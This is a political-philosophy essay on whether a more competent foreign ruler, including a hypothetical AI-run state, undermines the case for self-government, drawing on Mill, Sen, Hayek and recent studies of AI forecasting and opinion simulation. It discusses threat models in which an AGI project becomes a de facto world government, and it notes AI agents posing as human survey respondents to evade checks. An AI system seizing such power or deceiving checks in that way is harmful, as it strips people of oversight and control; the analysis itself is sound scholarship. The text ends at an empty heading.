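# Whether a more competent outside ruler defeats the case for self-government

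## What the instrumental case for self-government claims

Self-government means that the members of a political community control the institutions that govern them. Its opposite is rule by an outsider, meaning a state, company or other body that neither belongs to the people it rules nor answers to them. The European empires were outsiders to most of Asia and Africa, and much of the evidence on the subject still comes from disputes over them.

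An instrumental argument defends a form of government by its results, such as peace, health or freedom from hunger. A non-instrumental argument appeals to something else, such as the equality of citizens or their authorship of the laws they live under. One old instrumental argument for self-government is that foreigners govern badly because they do not know the people they rule and have little reason to serve them.

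### The argument in four steps

1. The test of a government is how the people under it fare.
2. Outsiders lack the knowledge to govern a people well.
3. Outsiders lack the incentive to govern a people well.
4. So peoples should govern themselves.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of the knowledge premise in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He was writing about dependencies, his word for territories that are subject to another state but have no equal voice in its legislature. Later in the same chapter he added the incentive premise, and he assumed throughout that "the good of the governed is the proper business of a government". Mill knew this kind of government from his own work. In 1823, at seventeen, he joined the London office of the East India Company, a trading company that had come to rule much of India, and he drafted its despatches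 for thirty-five years, until Britain abolished the Company as a political body.

Mill ranked peoples by their supposed stage of civilisation, a ranking few would now defend, and thought that Canada and Australia were ready for representative government and India was not. He held that foreign rule over a people who were not ready was "as legitimate as any other" if it did most to speed their improvement. This is consistent with his explanation of why outsiders govern badly, because the difficulties he described are ones that a good enough administration might partly overcome.

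The economist Amartya Sen came to the question as a subject of the same empire. He was nine, and at school in Santiniketan, when famine reached Bengal in 1943. Sen (2022), in *Economist and philosopher Amartya Sen on the memories that shaped his research*, recalls the first victim he met, a man barely coherent after nearly a month without food. By September, he and those around him thought that perhaps 100,000 destitute people had passed through on their way to Calcutta, drawn by false rumours of government relief. The famine killed between two and three million people. Sen later drew on such cases in an argument about the incentives of rulers who need not fear elections or newspapers.

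### What follows if outsiders can govern well

Someone who accepts only the first of the four steps supports self-government conditionally. If outsiders knew enough and cared enough, and the governed fared better under them, that person would have to support outside rule.

In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, the political theorist Anna Stilz (2015) uses this point against what she calls the instrumentalist view of decolonisation, on which colonies had a claim to independence because their rulers governed them unjustly. King Leopold's Congo is an easy case for that view because officials there held families hostage until the men brought in their quota of rubber. The view has more difficulty with a colonial power that reforms. Stilz describes campaigners who fought forced labour and lynching in the colonies while accepting colonial rule itself, and the League of Nations' mandate system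 of 1919, which required annual reports from the ruling powers and publicised abuses. If reformed colonial rule really would have been better than independence, the first step alone implies that these reformers were asking for the right thing. Stilz expects most readers to find even benevolent colonialism objectionable, but her reasons for objecting to it are non-instrumental.

An instrumentalist might avoid the conclusion by setting a lower bar. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whom Stilz takes as her example, requires a state to do a credible job of protecting basic human rights, by means that respect those rights, rather than to be the best government available. He adds that no state is legitimate if it arose by displacing a legitimate one through serious injustice. Together these rules would protect a merely decent home government from a better foreign one that seized power. But Stilz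 points out that the rule against displacement does not rest on Buchanan's account of human rights, and she finds it unclear what it does rest on. An instrumentalist might base it on the harm that follows when states feel free to conquer one another. That is a serious reply, but it is still a claim about results, and it would not count against a takeover that did no such harm.

An outsider still has to answer both premises, because either can support the conclusion without the other. A well-meaning ruler who does not understand a country can ruin it, and a ruler who understands it perfectly but cares nothing for it may do worse.

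For the first step, outside rule also has to compare well with the life people would have had without it, including whatever they would have learned from foreigners through trade and study. Sen (2021), in *Illusions of empire*, warns against judging British rule by comparing India in 1757 with India in 1947, because India would have changed over those two centuries without the British. He imagines that Commodore Perry, who sailed four American warships into the bay of Edo in 1853, had conquered Japan instead of making a show of force. A before-and-after comparison would then have credited the Americans with changes that the Japanese in fact made themselves after 1868. Sen thinks nobody can work out with any confidence how India as a whole would have fared without British rule.

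### Self-government without democracy, and democracy without self-government

In a democracy, all adult members of the community share control through elections. Sen (1999) insists in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that they also share it through free discussion and uncensored news. A country ruled by its own generals has no outside ruler, but most of its people have no say. It governs itself only in the sense that its rulers are members of the community.

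People can also have democracy without self-determination, the claim of a people as a group to decide its own political status and institutions. Ireland elected members to the British House of Commons from 1801 until its independence in 1922, and in the 1950s France gave full citizenship, with the vote, to all adults in Algeria. Stilz adds an invented case in which France overthrows Qaddafi in 2011, annexes Libya, governs it justly and gives every Libyan the same rights as other French citizens. The Libyans would have gained a democracy, but they would be some six million people in a state of 72 million, with no institutions under their separate control.

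The two premises of the old argument, local knowledge and incentives, support different kinds of government. Local knowledge favours any native ruler, even a dictator, since he too grew up with the language and the customs. But a dictator whom nobody can remove may have little more incentive to serve his people than a viceroy has. Sen's claim about famine covers only countries that are both independent and democratic, with a relatively free press. One of his main contrasts is China, where nearly 30 million people died between 1958 and 1961 under a government of their own countrymen. If that is right, the argument from incentives supports democratic self-government much more than it supports independence as such. The case for a competent outside ruler would then be stronger where the alternative is a local despot than where it is a working local democracy.

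### Why AI makes the question live

The fully competent outsider, long a thought experiment for philosophers, has become a practical question because some researchers now expect AI to give one state or company an enormous lead in capability over everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by William MacAskill with Rose Hadshar, describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can) might become a de facto world government.

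A project building AGI must decide whose instructions and which principles the system follows, and the obvious choice is to give the project's own governing board the last word. If AGI then sped up AI research so much that it soon produced systems far beyond human ability, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop rivals from building the same thing. It would then determine what happened to everyone else, including whether to hand power back.

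Forethought treats this scenario as one possibility among several and presents the note as work in progress. The scenario depends on how fast the acceleration is, how long it lasts and how far one project can carry it without outside suppliers. It also depends on who runs the project, since a government could seize control of a private company before the company grew more powerful than the government, and other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making components to get a share. Even if the project could disarm every army, that would not show that it could govern another country well or run its school system.

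The note nonetheless contains an instrumental argument of the old type. It favours control by a coalition of democracies over control by all countries, partly because a global vote might bring authoritarian rule nearer. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, against 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join such a project. Peoples outside the coalition would thus be denied a vote, for the sake of a better result, in a body that might end up ruling them. Forethought holds this view weakly. It also wants countries outside the coalition to receive large benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty, partly because the prospect of such a government might drive them to sabotage or attack.

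Countries are already making more modest bargains. George (2026), in *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid*, describes a five-year health agreement between Kenya and the United States, worth about $2.5 billion, which gives the United States access to Kenyan health information systems. Kenya's Court of Appeal let it proceed in October 2026 while a legal challenge continued. Kenya still governs itself, but countries enter such deals out of real need. George notes that Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 patients, less than a quarter of the level at which the World Health Organization declares a shortage.

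### Aldmark's offer to Benora

If that kind of bargain went much further, it would become an offer to govern. In a hypothetical rich state, Aldmark, AI systems run the taxes, courts, hospitals and schools better than any human civil service has done. Benora is a poorer country with an elected government. Its clinics lack staff, its courts run years behind, and much of its budget disappears before it reaches anyone. Aldmark proposes to take over Benora's administration for an indefinite period and promises to take no profit. Aldmark's systems would speak every Benoran language and could consult every household. Benorans would keep their property, their religion and their freedom of speech. They would have no vote in Aldmark and no power to dismiss the new administration, so Benora would become a dependency in Mill's sense.

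Aldmark says that it would govern Benora better than Benorans do. That could mean any of three things:

- **Ability:** Aldmark has the power to produce better results for Benorans than they would produce themselves.
- **Disposition:** Aldmark is ready to use that power for Benorans, and not for itself or others.
- **Assurance:** Benorans can know that Aldmark has both, and can count on both lasting.

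Aldmark's success at home is some evidence of ability, though Benora is a different country. It is hardly evidence of disposition, because there Aldmark's government serves its own voters. Any argument for or against outside rule has to address all three questions, and it is easy to mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the others.

Recent writing on government by AI shows the slide. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) lists the usual grounds for such government: AI sees more than people do, judges more consistently because it is free of their biases and moods, and is more neutral because it has no interests at stake. The first two grounds concern ability, and the third concerns disposition. The list omits assurance, which is where the paper finds a problem. It predicts that the governed will face a black box they cannot audit, while the power to correct mistakes becomes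 concentrated among developers and operators. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises a similar difficulty, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls's view that political power needs a justification all citizens can follow. Citizens might be unable to follow a superintelligent ruler's reasoning.

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) is more hopeful. It starts from administrative law, which has long dealt with legislatures that hand power to expert agencies and then struggle to keep those agencies faithful to their purpose. It suggests that AI might ease this trade-off between competence and faithfulness, because people may come to see why an AI system acts as it does more clearly than they can with a human official. That may be true, but Aldmark's engineers could have that insight while Benorans would have to rely on what the engineers told them.

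The lack of assurance matters even to someone who cares only about results. Suppose that, on a single scale of how well they fare, Benorans would score 50 under their own governments, averaging good ones with bad, 80 under Aldmark if it keeps its promises, and 10 if it breaks them. If *p* is the probability that Aldmark keeps its promises, the offer is worth taking when 80*p* + 10(1 − *p*) is greater than 50, which means that *p* must exceed 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If the bad outcome is a catastrophe scored at −100, the threshold rises to 5/6, or about 83 per cent, even though Aldmark is just as competent. An indefinite term makes the threshold harder to reach, because a one-in-twenty chance of betrayal in each decade leaves only about a 60 per cent chance that Aldmark keeps its promises for a century. Voters can accept a greater risk of a bad government when they can remove it at the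 next election.

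## What foreign rulers do not know about the people they rule

People who cannot remove their rulers depend heavily on how well those rulers understand them. In chapter 18 of *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill gave several reasons to expect foreign rulers to understand their subjects poorly. AI helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

### What Mill thought foreigners missed

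Most obviously, foreign rulers are unfamiliar with local laws and customs. Mill thought a native of ordinary practical ability knows almost by instinct how his society works, while a foreigner learns it slowly and never completely. For example, a tax official who grew up in a district knows which fields a family farms and which it only claims.

Foreign rulers also lack an intuitive sense of how people will react to a measure. Rulers begin by imagining their own reaction, which is usually a fair guide at home but misleads them abroad, because people with other habits and beliefs react differently to the same measure. Even an official who knows all of the country's laws could therefore fail to foresee a riot.

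Foreign rulers rely on informants to fill the gaps in their knowledge, but they cannot tell which informants are honest. People who fear or dislike a government seldom approach it unless they want something, so those who come forward are unrepresentative. Mill thinks officials worsen the problem by mistaking servility for trustworthiness.

An official who lacks a fact may realise it and ask, but the public in the ruling country does not know what it is missing. Mill wrote that the English knew too little about India even to suspect what made Indians prosperous or wretched, so they could overlook a disaster and protest against a sound policy. When they did take up an Indian cause, it was often that of landholders who resented any check on what they extorted from the poor, who had no way of reaching London themselves.

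### The Bible in government schools

Mill's main example is a demand, common in England when he wrote, that government schools in India teach the Bible to pupils if they or their parents wanted it. The plan's English supporters thought it was perfectly fair because the lessons were voluntary.

Mill expected Indian parents to conclude that the schools meant to convert their children and that the promise of choice was a cover. They would reason that a government does not pay teachers and put its officials to work without a purpose, and that a government strong enough to rule India would not pursue a purpose half-heartedly. Hindu parents had a particular reason for alarm, since they believed that a child could lose the privileges of Hinduism through a merely physical act. Parents would feel reassured only if the lessons made no converts at all, and any success would endanger the schools and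 perhaps British rule.

The English supporters of the plan relied on a promise without seeing that it was worthless to people who disbelieved it. Reading more about Hinduism would not have been enough to correct this mistake, because they also needed to know how they looked to Indian parents. Mill pointed out that they could have worked some of this out at home. English Protestants would not send their children to a Catholic seminary whatever it promised, and Irish Catholics kept theirs out of schools that might make them Protestants.

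His own evidence was thin. He made claims about what every "Asiatic" believes, though he had never been to India. If he was nevertheless right about the schools, a foreigner can learn a good deal about how people will react by reading despatches in London for decades.

Mill thought that work and training could reduce foreign rulers' ignorance. He wanted officials to go out young, begin at the bottom and rise only if they proved fit, and he complained that the East India Company eventually promoted nearly everyone. He exempted the Viceroy from this path, who needed great general ability and enough judgement to recognise and use other people's local knowledge. Mill therefore allowed that foreign rulers could learn enough, but his argument implied that this takes rare ability and years of work. AI may make both easier to supply.

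### Knowledge that stays with the people who have it

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) gave a reason to doubt that labour and ability are enough. He argued against the central planning of an economy, whoever does the planning. Planning would be a problem of pure logic if one mind had all the relevant information about people's preferences and the available means, but that information exists only in scattered and often contradictory pieces held by different people. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about a house that will be free for a month.

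Hayek thought officials could not gather knowledge of local circumstances as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. The facts also change daily, as when one supplier fails to deliver and another has to step in at once to keep a factory running. Some of the knowledge has never been put into words. People follow habits and rules that they cannot explain, and these let them benefit from knowledge that none of them has individually.

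Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin, though hardly any of them need to know about the mine.

This argument supports self-government less directly than it may seem to, because most of it does not apply to a foreign ruler who leaves markets alone, while it does apply to a native government that plans the economy from its capital. Under Aldmark's offer, Benorans would keep their property and presumably their markets. Hayek's objection would then apply to decisions the government makes itself, such as which road to repair first. He would recommend leaving those decisions to people on the spot, and Aldmark could do that by letting local officials make them.

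In *National Self-Determination* (1990), the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz discuss "encompassing groups", whose culture shapes most areas of their members' lives and whose members see belonging as an important part of who they are. Nations are the usual example. Such a culture rests on tacit conventions about what is appropriate and valuable. Margalit and Raz hold that members are "best placed to judge whether their group's prosperity will be jeopardized" without political independence, and so should normally decide whether to have it.

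Their claim is narrower than the idea that a people always knows its own interests best. They think independent observers may judge more reliably than a group's members whether the group will face persecution. They also say that an impartial tribunal would be a far better judge of whether a group should govern itself, but they leave the decision with the group because no international body could be relied on to enforce a tribunal's rulings. Members have the last word on whether they feel at home or humiliated, because these feelings affect their well-being even when they rest on a mistake. But an observer can learn about such feelings by asking. If a competent and impartial tribunal existed and could enforce its rulings, this argument would favour letting it decide. Aldmark would not qualify, however much it knew, because it would be judging its own claim to rule.

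Members of a community can also be badly wrong about each other. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) draws on a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69 per cent were willing to give 1 per cent of their income to help address climate change, but people thought only 43 per cent were. A foreigner with the survey results would have known how willing residents of these countries were to contribute, which the residents themselves tended to underestimate.

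### What AI can learn from the record

Much of what colonial officials spent years learning about law and custom can now be learned by reading. Aldmark's systems could read every Benoran statute, judgment and newspaper within days. How well they understood these texts would depend partly on the language. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave models the same content and questions in English and in other languages, and found that the quality of answers tended to drop more in languages with fewer digital resources (a correlation of −0.59 across 16 languages).

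Asking about a culture in its own language does not reliably help either. In *The Masked Advantage* (2026), models answered culture-specific questions better in Chinese and French than in English translation, but for most other languages they did better in English. Arabic was an exception when the model came from the United Arab Emirates. A model built in Benora might therefore contain information about Benora that Aldmark's lacks.

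Unwritten custom is harder for an outsider to learn, and so is a sense of how people will react. Researchers have tested something close to this sense by asking language models to predict how groups of people answer surveys. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, compared several methods on recent European opinion surveys. Each model received a question, the national result and a description of a group, and had to predict the group's answers. The test contained 382 differences between a group and its country that were too large to be sampling noise. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got the direction right for 79 to 83 per cent of them, with half credit where they left the national figure unchanged. A statistical method based on how the same groups had answered earlier questions got 77 per cent. On questions with new wording, moving just 3 to 4 per cent of answers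 to another option would have made the Claude predictions match the real results. Imam's company sells a competing model, so it had little reason to favour Claude.

These are good results, but the models already had the national figure, which somebody had obtained by asking people in the country. Imam's own model shows how much can depend on such a starting point. It was used to predict how public-transport riders would respond to the closure of a metro section. Given a standard estimate of how people react to longer journeys, it predicted that about 12 per cent would change their behaviour. Without the estimate, it predicted 45 per cent, and that figure hardly varied with the length of the delay. The closure has not happened yet, so nobody can check either prediction, but a forecast that barely responds to the size of the inconvenience is a poor guide to how people will react to a measure.

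AI models are much worse at predicting individuals than populations. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models, the strongest of them Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions about values from 63 countries. Most of the models came fairly close to the real distribution of answers. But when asked how a particular person had answered, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a simple table of what people of the same country, age, sex and education usually say.

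The models' answers also exaggerated how strongly people's identities predict their opinions. In American data, political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but in the simulated answers they explained up to 67 per cent. The larger models' answers were at least as stereotyped as those of the smallest one. An official who relied on such a system might think that the people of a province agreed when they were deeply divided.

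*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) offers a possible reason for the stereotyping. It tested two small open models on 42 questions from the European Social Survey, covering 30 countries. When a model was given only a respondent's sex, age and year of birth, its average answers for the countries were unrelated to the real averages. Adding the country's name raised the typical correlation to 0.52, and further personal detail brought no consistent gain. Some country rankings were reversed, though labelling the ends of the answer scale in words largely fixed this. The average of neighbouring countries predicted a country's actual level on a question much more accurately than the models did, with a typical error of about 6 per cent of the scale, compared with 18 per cent for the models.

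Wang suggests that the models reflect what people say publicly about a country rather than what its residents report about themselves. The models did comparatively well on trust in the police and parliament, which people often write about, and badly on how safe people feel walking home after dark. If that is right, the models had roughly the information a well-read foreigner would have without speaking to anyone there.

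The largest of these studies, *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), gave four models the profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries and had them predict each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The predictions were off by 1.6 to 1.8 points on average, compared with 1.4 for an ordinary regression fitted to other people's answers in the same survey. The models understated the differences between countries, whereas those in the study by Chen and colleagues exaggerated differences between groups, so a ruler could not correct for the errors by always adjusting in the same direction. The models also gave too little weight to how free people felt, which could lead a foreign ruler who relied on them to underestimate how much freedom matters to the people they rule.

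The models did worst in poorer and less connected countries. Powdthavee and Geiger found the same pattern when they asked models to predict what people believe about their compatriots' willingness to pay for climate action. The best model was off by about five percentage points on average, as accurate as a regression, but errors were larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet use. Benora has both low incomes and low internet use.

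Models also do poorly on religion, the subject of Mill's example. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with large surveys in India and 11 other Asian countries and territories. The models broadly matched public opinion on social questions but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. Asking in a local language only partly corrected this.

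Most of these studies used models well behind the best of late 2026, and the two small ones Wang tested are even further behind. Stronger systems may close some of the gaps, although larger size did not fix the stereotyping. The regressions and lookup tables also had an advantage because researchers had fitted them to real people's answers. Aldmark could gain the same advantage by running surveys in Benora, and AI would make them far cheaper to run and analyse. On this evidence, AI is better at extrapolating from answers people have already given than at predicting their answers without asking them.

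### Predicting what will happen

Governing also requires predicting events, such as whether a harvest will fail or a bank will collapse, and AI has improved very fast at this. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of professional forecasters with the best AI bots. The professionals had a clear lead in 2025, but it had nearly gone by spring 2026, and Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August. Ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best bots, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

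*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd among 1,130 entrants in the spring Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. The news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places that September. The Forecasting Research Institute compared AI models with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on its own test and concluded that the models had likely matched them (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

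An outsider with these tools would know more about what is likely to happen than any colonial government did, and probably more than Benora's own ministers. The contests favour questions with a clear public answer, though, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The question of whether parents will quietly take their daughters out of a new school has the same form, but someone has to think of asking it.

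AI can ease this difficulty, which Mill saw in the English public. A system that has read everything about Benora could warn Aldmark's officials about problems they had never considered. It would also need to detect gaps in its own knowledge. Imam tested a rule for deciding, for each survey, whether to use a model's adjustments or fall back on the national figure. On a transit operator's survey, where the adjustments made predictions worse, the rule rejected nearly all of them. But it first had to be calibrated on real answers to half of the survey's questions, because the signs of a bad prediction differed between surveys. AI could also explain Benora to any voter in Aldmark who asked, but Mill thought the English public lacked interest as well as information.

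### Does AI answer Hayek?

One argument that a more competent outside ruler defeats the case for self-government is that the problem Hayek saw in central planning came from the limits of human staff and paper records. He objected that planners relied on statistics, which lump unlike things together. A planning ministry in 1945 worked from totals because no staff could read every invoice and letter. AI systems can read them all without reducing them to totals, and they can interview shippers and estate agents every morning. They may also pick up regularities that people act on but cannot put into words, because much of what they learn from examples is of this kind. Hayek allowed that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same result as the market.

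A defender of Hayek can reply that he thought planners lacked information rather than faster calculation, and that some of this information does not exist until somebody has a reason to look for it. The shipper finds the half-empty steamer because he will profit from filling it. If Aldmark took over both the decision and the profit, the shipper might stop looking. Hayek writes that a person's special knowledge is useful only if the decision is left to him or made with his active cooperation. The governed also get AI, and if every Benoran business uses it to change its plans by the hour, a planner has more to keep up with.

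There is some evidence on whether AI can forecast better than a market price. ForecastBench includes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as an estimate of their likelihood. According to *The copier line*, a forum post from August 2026, 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. That fits Hayek's view that a price combines more knowledge than any one participant has. The support is limited, because a forecaster could be slightly better than the price without the results clearly showing it, and betting markets cover only a small part of what a government has to decide.

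Both sides could accept that AI removes much of Hayek's difficulty for knowledge that is recorded or that people will readily state when asked. They could also accept that the planner still needs people's cooperation when knowledge depends on their effort or willingness to share it. Prices and profits can secure that cooperation in a market, but a government that wants to know why patients avoid a clinic usually has to rely on trust.

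### What people tell only rulers they trust

Aldmark could measure Benora's rainfall, crop yields and road traffic without anyone's goodwill, but it would need people's goodwill to learn whether a village headman takes bribes, or what a congregation says after the service about the new administration. People tell such things to someone they expect to use the information well, or at least not against them.

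AI removes part of Mill's problem with informants. An AI administration that speaks every language does not need interpreters or have to rely on the few people who seek it out. It can ask every household the same questions and check the answers against each other and against records. This would catch many individual liars, but not a falsehood that everyone has reason to tell, such as when every family in a village says the headman is honest because they are all afraid of him.

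AI also gives dishonest informants new tools. Wang notes that AI agents can now pass as human survey respondents and evade the standard checks. A landlord who once had to bribe three witnesses could submit complaints from three thousand invented tenants. Aldmark could verify everyone's identity, but then nobody could complain anonymously.

Surveillance could give a foreign ruler some of the information that people will not volunteer. Phone records would show who avoids the clinic, though not why. But people who know that a ruler is watching have reason to change their behaviour, and they will try hardest to hide their opinion of the ruler. If 90 per cent of Benorans told Aldmark that they approved of its administration, they might be content or merely careful. A promise of anonymity would help only if they believed it, and Indian parents in Mill's example did not believe a promise about Bible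 lessons.

People also hide things from a native dictator, so this problem counts less against foreign rulers as such than against rulers people fear. Sometimes a foreigner has an advantage. A woman may tell a foreign doctor what she hides from a neighbour, and litigants may speak more freely before a judge who has no cousins in the town. In other cases, as Sen holds, people may have no settled opinion to disclose until they have argued the matter among themselves.

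Foreign rulers can therefore learn some of what they don't know. Whether they do depends less on how clever their systems are than on whether people have reason to think the rulers will act for the people's benefit. That depends on what the rulers stand to gain or lose by doing so.

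## Why foreign rulers have weak reasons to serve the governed

A colonial governor answered to a minister, the minister to a parliament and the parliament to voters in the ruling country. In chapter 18 of *Considerations*, Mill denied that this chain protects the people of the colony. He wrote that "responsibility to the governed is the greatest of all securities for good government", while "responsibility to somebody else" may as easily do harm as good. He thought this should be obvious and complained that hardly anyone seemed aware of it.

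An accountable ruler must answer to someone who can judge its conduct and penalize or remove it, so it has a reason to please whoever holds that power. In a democracy, the voters who judge a policy also live with its results, but in a dependency the judging is done by a different people. Even if Aldmark were a model democracy, its ministers would gain or lose office over what Aldmark's voters noticed and cared about in Benora.

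### How a free country misgoverns another

Mill asked his readers to imagine how the English would be governed if they knew and cared as little about their own affairs as about India's. He thought even this comparison understated the problem, because a people with no interest in politics would leave its government alone, whereas the English occasionally interfered in India, almost always in the wrong place.

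The English at home interfered in India most often for the sake of English settlers. Settlers had friends and newspapers in England and shared a language with the public, so their complaints were heard when Indians' were not. Mill thought settlers were the people who most needed restraint, because they had the pride of conquerors without any responsibility. Settlers treated the simplest protection of Indians as an injury to their business. A liberal habit of mind made this worse, because the English presumed that the government was wrong in any dispute with an individual. When settlers attacked a rule that protected Indians, ministers usually found it safer to drop the rule than to defend it.

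Mill saw the same pattern in French Algeria and in the lands the United States had taken from Mexico. He also cited Spanish America, where the Spanish government sincerely tried to protect native peoples from the colonists, with little success. He doubted that it would even have tried if it had been accountable to the Spanish public, who would have sided with the colonists as their Christian friends and relations. On this account, making the ruling country more democratic can weaken protection for the people it rules abroad.

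Goodwill in England did not solve the problem, because only powerful Indians could reach English sympathisers. Besides the landholders, Mill mentions deposed rulers who had abused their power, kept their wealth and still found advocates in Parliament and the press. Cabinet ministers were no better placed to help, because they were thinking about English politics, seldom stayed in office long enough to take an intelligent interest in India, and could mistake the views of two or three fluent speakers in Parliament for public opinion.

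He did allow that control from home had one benefit, which was that officials who may have to defend themselves in public have a reason to be careful. A debate can be useful even when most of the audience understands nothing, because one well-informed critic may matter more than thousands of ignorant ones.

These mechanisms can operate even when the administration is well informed. Suppose a mining company from Aldmark wants to divert a Benoran river. Even if Aldmark's AI systems showed the minister exactly which villages would lose their water, the minister would still have a reason to approve the plan, because the company's employees vote in Aldmark and the villagers do not. Aldmark's promise to take no profit would cover its government but not its companies.

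### Interests without defenders

In chapter 3 of the same book, Mill argued more generally that people's rights and interests are secure only when they are able and disposed to stand up for them. He thought that even a ruling class that means to be fair easily overlooks the interests of people it excludes, and when it does consider those interests, it sees them differently from the people who have them. His example was the British Parliament, to which workers then elected almost nobody. He doubted that a single leading member of either House thought workers had any case in their disputes with employers over strikes. He claimed only that the workers' view was sometimes as near the truth as their employers' and deserved a hearing.

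Mill's claim is too strong as a universal one. Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833 because a distant public cared enough to end the atrocity, though no enslaved person could vote. But the terms of abolition fit his claim well, since they favoured the slaveholders, who had many friends in Parliament. The slaveholders received £20 million in compensation. The people they had enslaved received nothing, and most had to keep working for them as unpaid "apprentices" for several years.

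AI could help a great deal when rulers merely overlook people's interests. Aldmark could give every Benoran household an AI advocate able to put its case as well as any barrister, in any language, at almost no cost. But the advocate could not force the administration to give way, and Aldmark would decide what it was allowed to argue. A vote conveys far less information than a well-drafted petition, but enough votes can remove a minister who ignores the voters.

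### The permanent expert body that Mill preferred

Mill concluded that Britain should keep governing India, but through a fairly permanent delegated body whose work ministers could only inspect and veto. His model was the East India Company in its last decades. It had stopped trading after 1833 and paid its shareholders a fixed dividend, so it had little to gain from governing badly.

Mill thought such a body had several advantages over a minister. It had no duty except to the governed, and it could plead their case when settlers or other interests had won over Parliament. Its members had usually trained in the country and spent their working lives administering it. They kept their posts when ministries fell, so their reputations depended on how the country fared. Appointments stayed out of party politics, where ministers use jobs to reward supporters and placate opponents. Because the Crown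 in effect chose the governors from outside the service, a governor had few friends or relations in it to promote.

Mill admitted that government by a delegated body was a limited remedy. "Real good government is not compatible with the conditions of the case", he wrote, and the only choice was between imperfect arrangements. No delegated body could fully share the interests of the people it governed. Mill was also defending his former employer, the East India Company.

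Mill also does not address the difference between having a duty to the governed and having to answer to them. Indians could dismiss neither the Company nor a minister. Mill offered professional pride and the removal of the most obvious temptations in place of accountability to the governed, which by his own principle is the greatest security for good government.

In some ways an AI administration would fit his description better than the Company did. It would be permanent and expert, it could spend its whole existence on Benora, and it would not seek wealth for itself or jobs for relatives. But Aldmark would control it and could change its instructions. The Company's officials could argue with a minister, delay or resign in protest, which was part of what made them useful to India.

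Forethought notes that, by default, the governing board of the project that built the system would have final control over it and could even amend the AI's written constitution. If a private company had built the system, either its chief executive or the company's governance as a whole would control it. In the second case, the chief executive might still outwit or ignore the board. Otherwise, the largest shareholders would have final control, and they are probably a small fraction of society. An instruction to serve only Benorans would therefore last only as long as whoever controlled the system chose to keep it.

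If the AI were harder to overrule, it would be closer to Mill's independent body, but Benorans would then depend on the AI's own dispositions, which they could not change either. Forethought proposes that any AGI project that might become a world government should run on an interim basis, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. A fixed term would help Benorans too, provided they still had bargaining power when it ended.

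### How much better would an outsider have to be?

The argument from incentives does not show that outsiders always govern worse, because enough competence could make up for weak incentives. A simple model shows how much competence that would take. Suppose that Benora's ruler has a budget of 100 a year, and that competence is the amount of welfare each unit of spending on the governed produces. Then:

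welfare = competence × spending on the governed

Suppose Benora's elected government has a competence of 1 and must spend 70 out of 100 on its people to stay in office. The other 30 goes to officials and their friends. Aldmark does not need Benoran votes, but it spends 30 on Benorans because it needs healthy workers, willing taxpayers and a quiet country.

| Ruler | Competence | Spending on the governed | Welfare |
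|---|---|---|---|
| Elected local government | 1 | 70 | 70 |
| Outsider | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| More competent outsider | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Outsider that no longer needs the people | 3 | 10 | 30 |

An outsider would have to be more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as competent as the local government to leave Benorans better off, so one who was twice as competent would leave them worse off. If the local ruler were instead a dictator of competence 1 who spent only 20 on his people, an outsider who spent 30 would serve them better even if he were no more competent. In these terms, Sen's claim that elections and a free press prevent famine means that they force a government to spend heavily when it matters most.

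In the last row of the table, AI systems do the work and generate the revenue, and machines keep order, so Aldmark no longer needs Benorans. It can cut its spending to 10 and keep the rest. At competence 3, Benorans would get 30, and Aldmark would now need a competence of 7 to match their own government. AI may thus make an outsider more competent but weaken its reasons to use that competence for the governed. The governed gain only if competence rises by a larger factor than spending falls.

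The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a good deal. Spending usually has diminishing returns, so a ruler who put the first 10 into vaccines and clean water might achieve well over a third of what 30 would achieve. The model also omits Aldmark's reasons for spending. If Aldmark spent 20 of its 30 because it needed Benorans and 10 because it cared about them, only the 10 would remain once AI removed the need. If it spent 10 out of need and 20 out of care, 20 would remain, and a competence of 4 would be enough to beat the local government. Whether Benorans should fear an outsider's independence from them therefore depends on how much the outsider cares about them. They would find this hard to observe while Aldmark still needed them, because need and goodwill would lead it to do many of the same things.

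### When the ruler no longer needs the people

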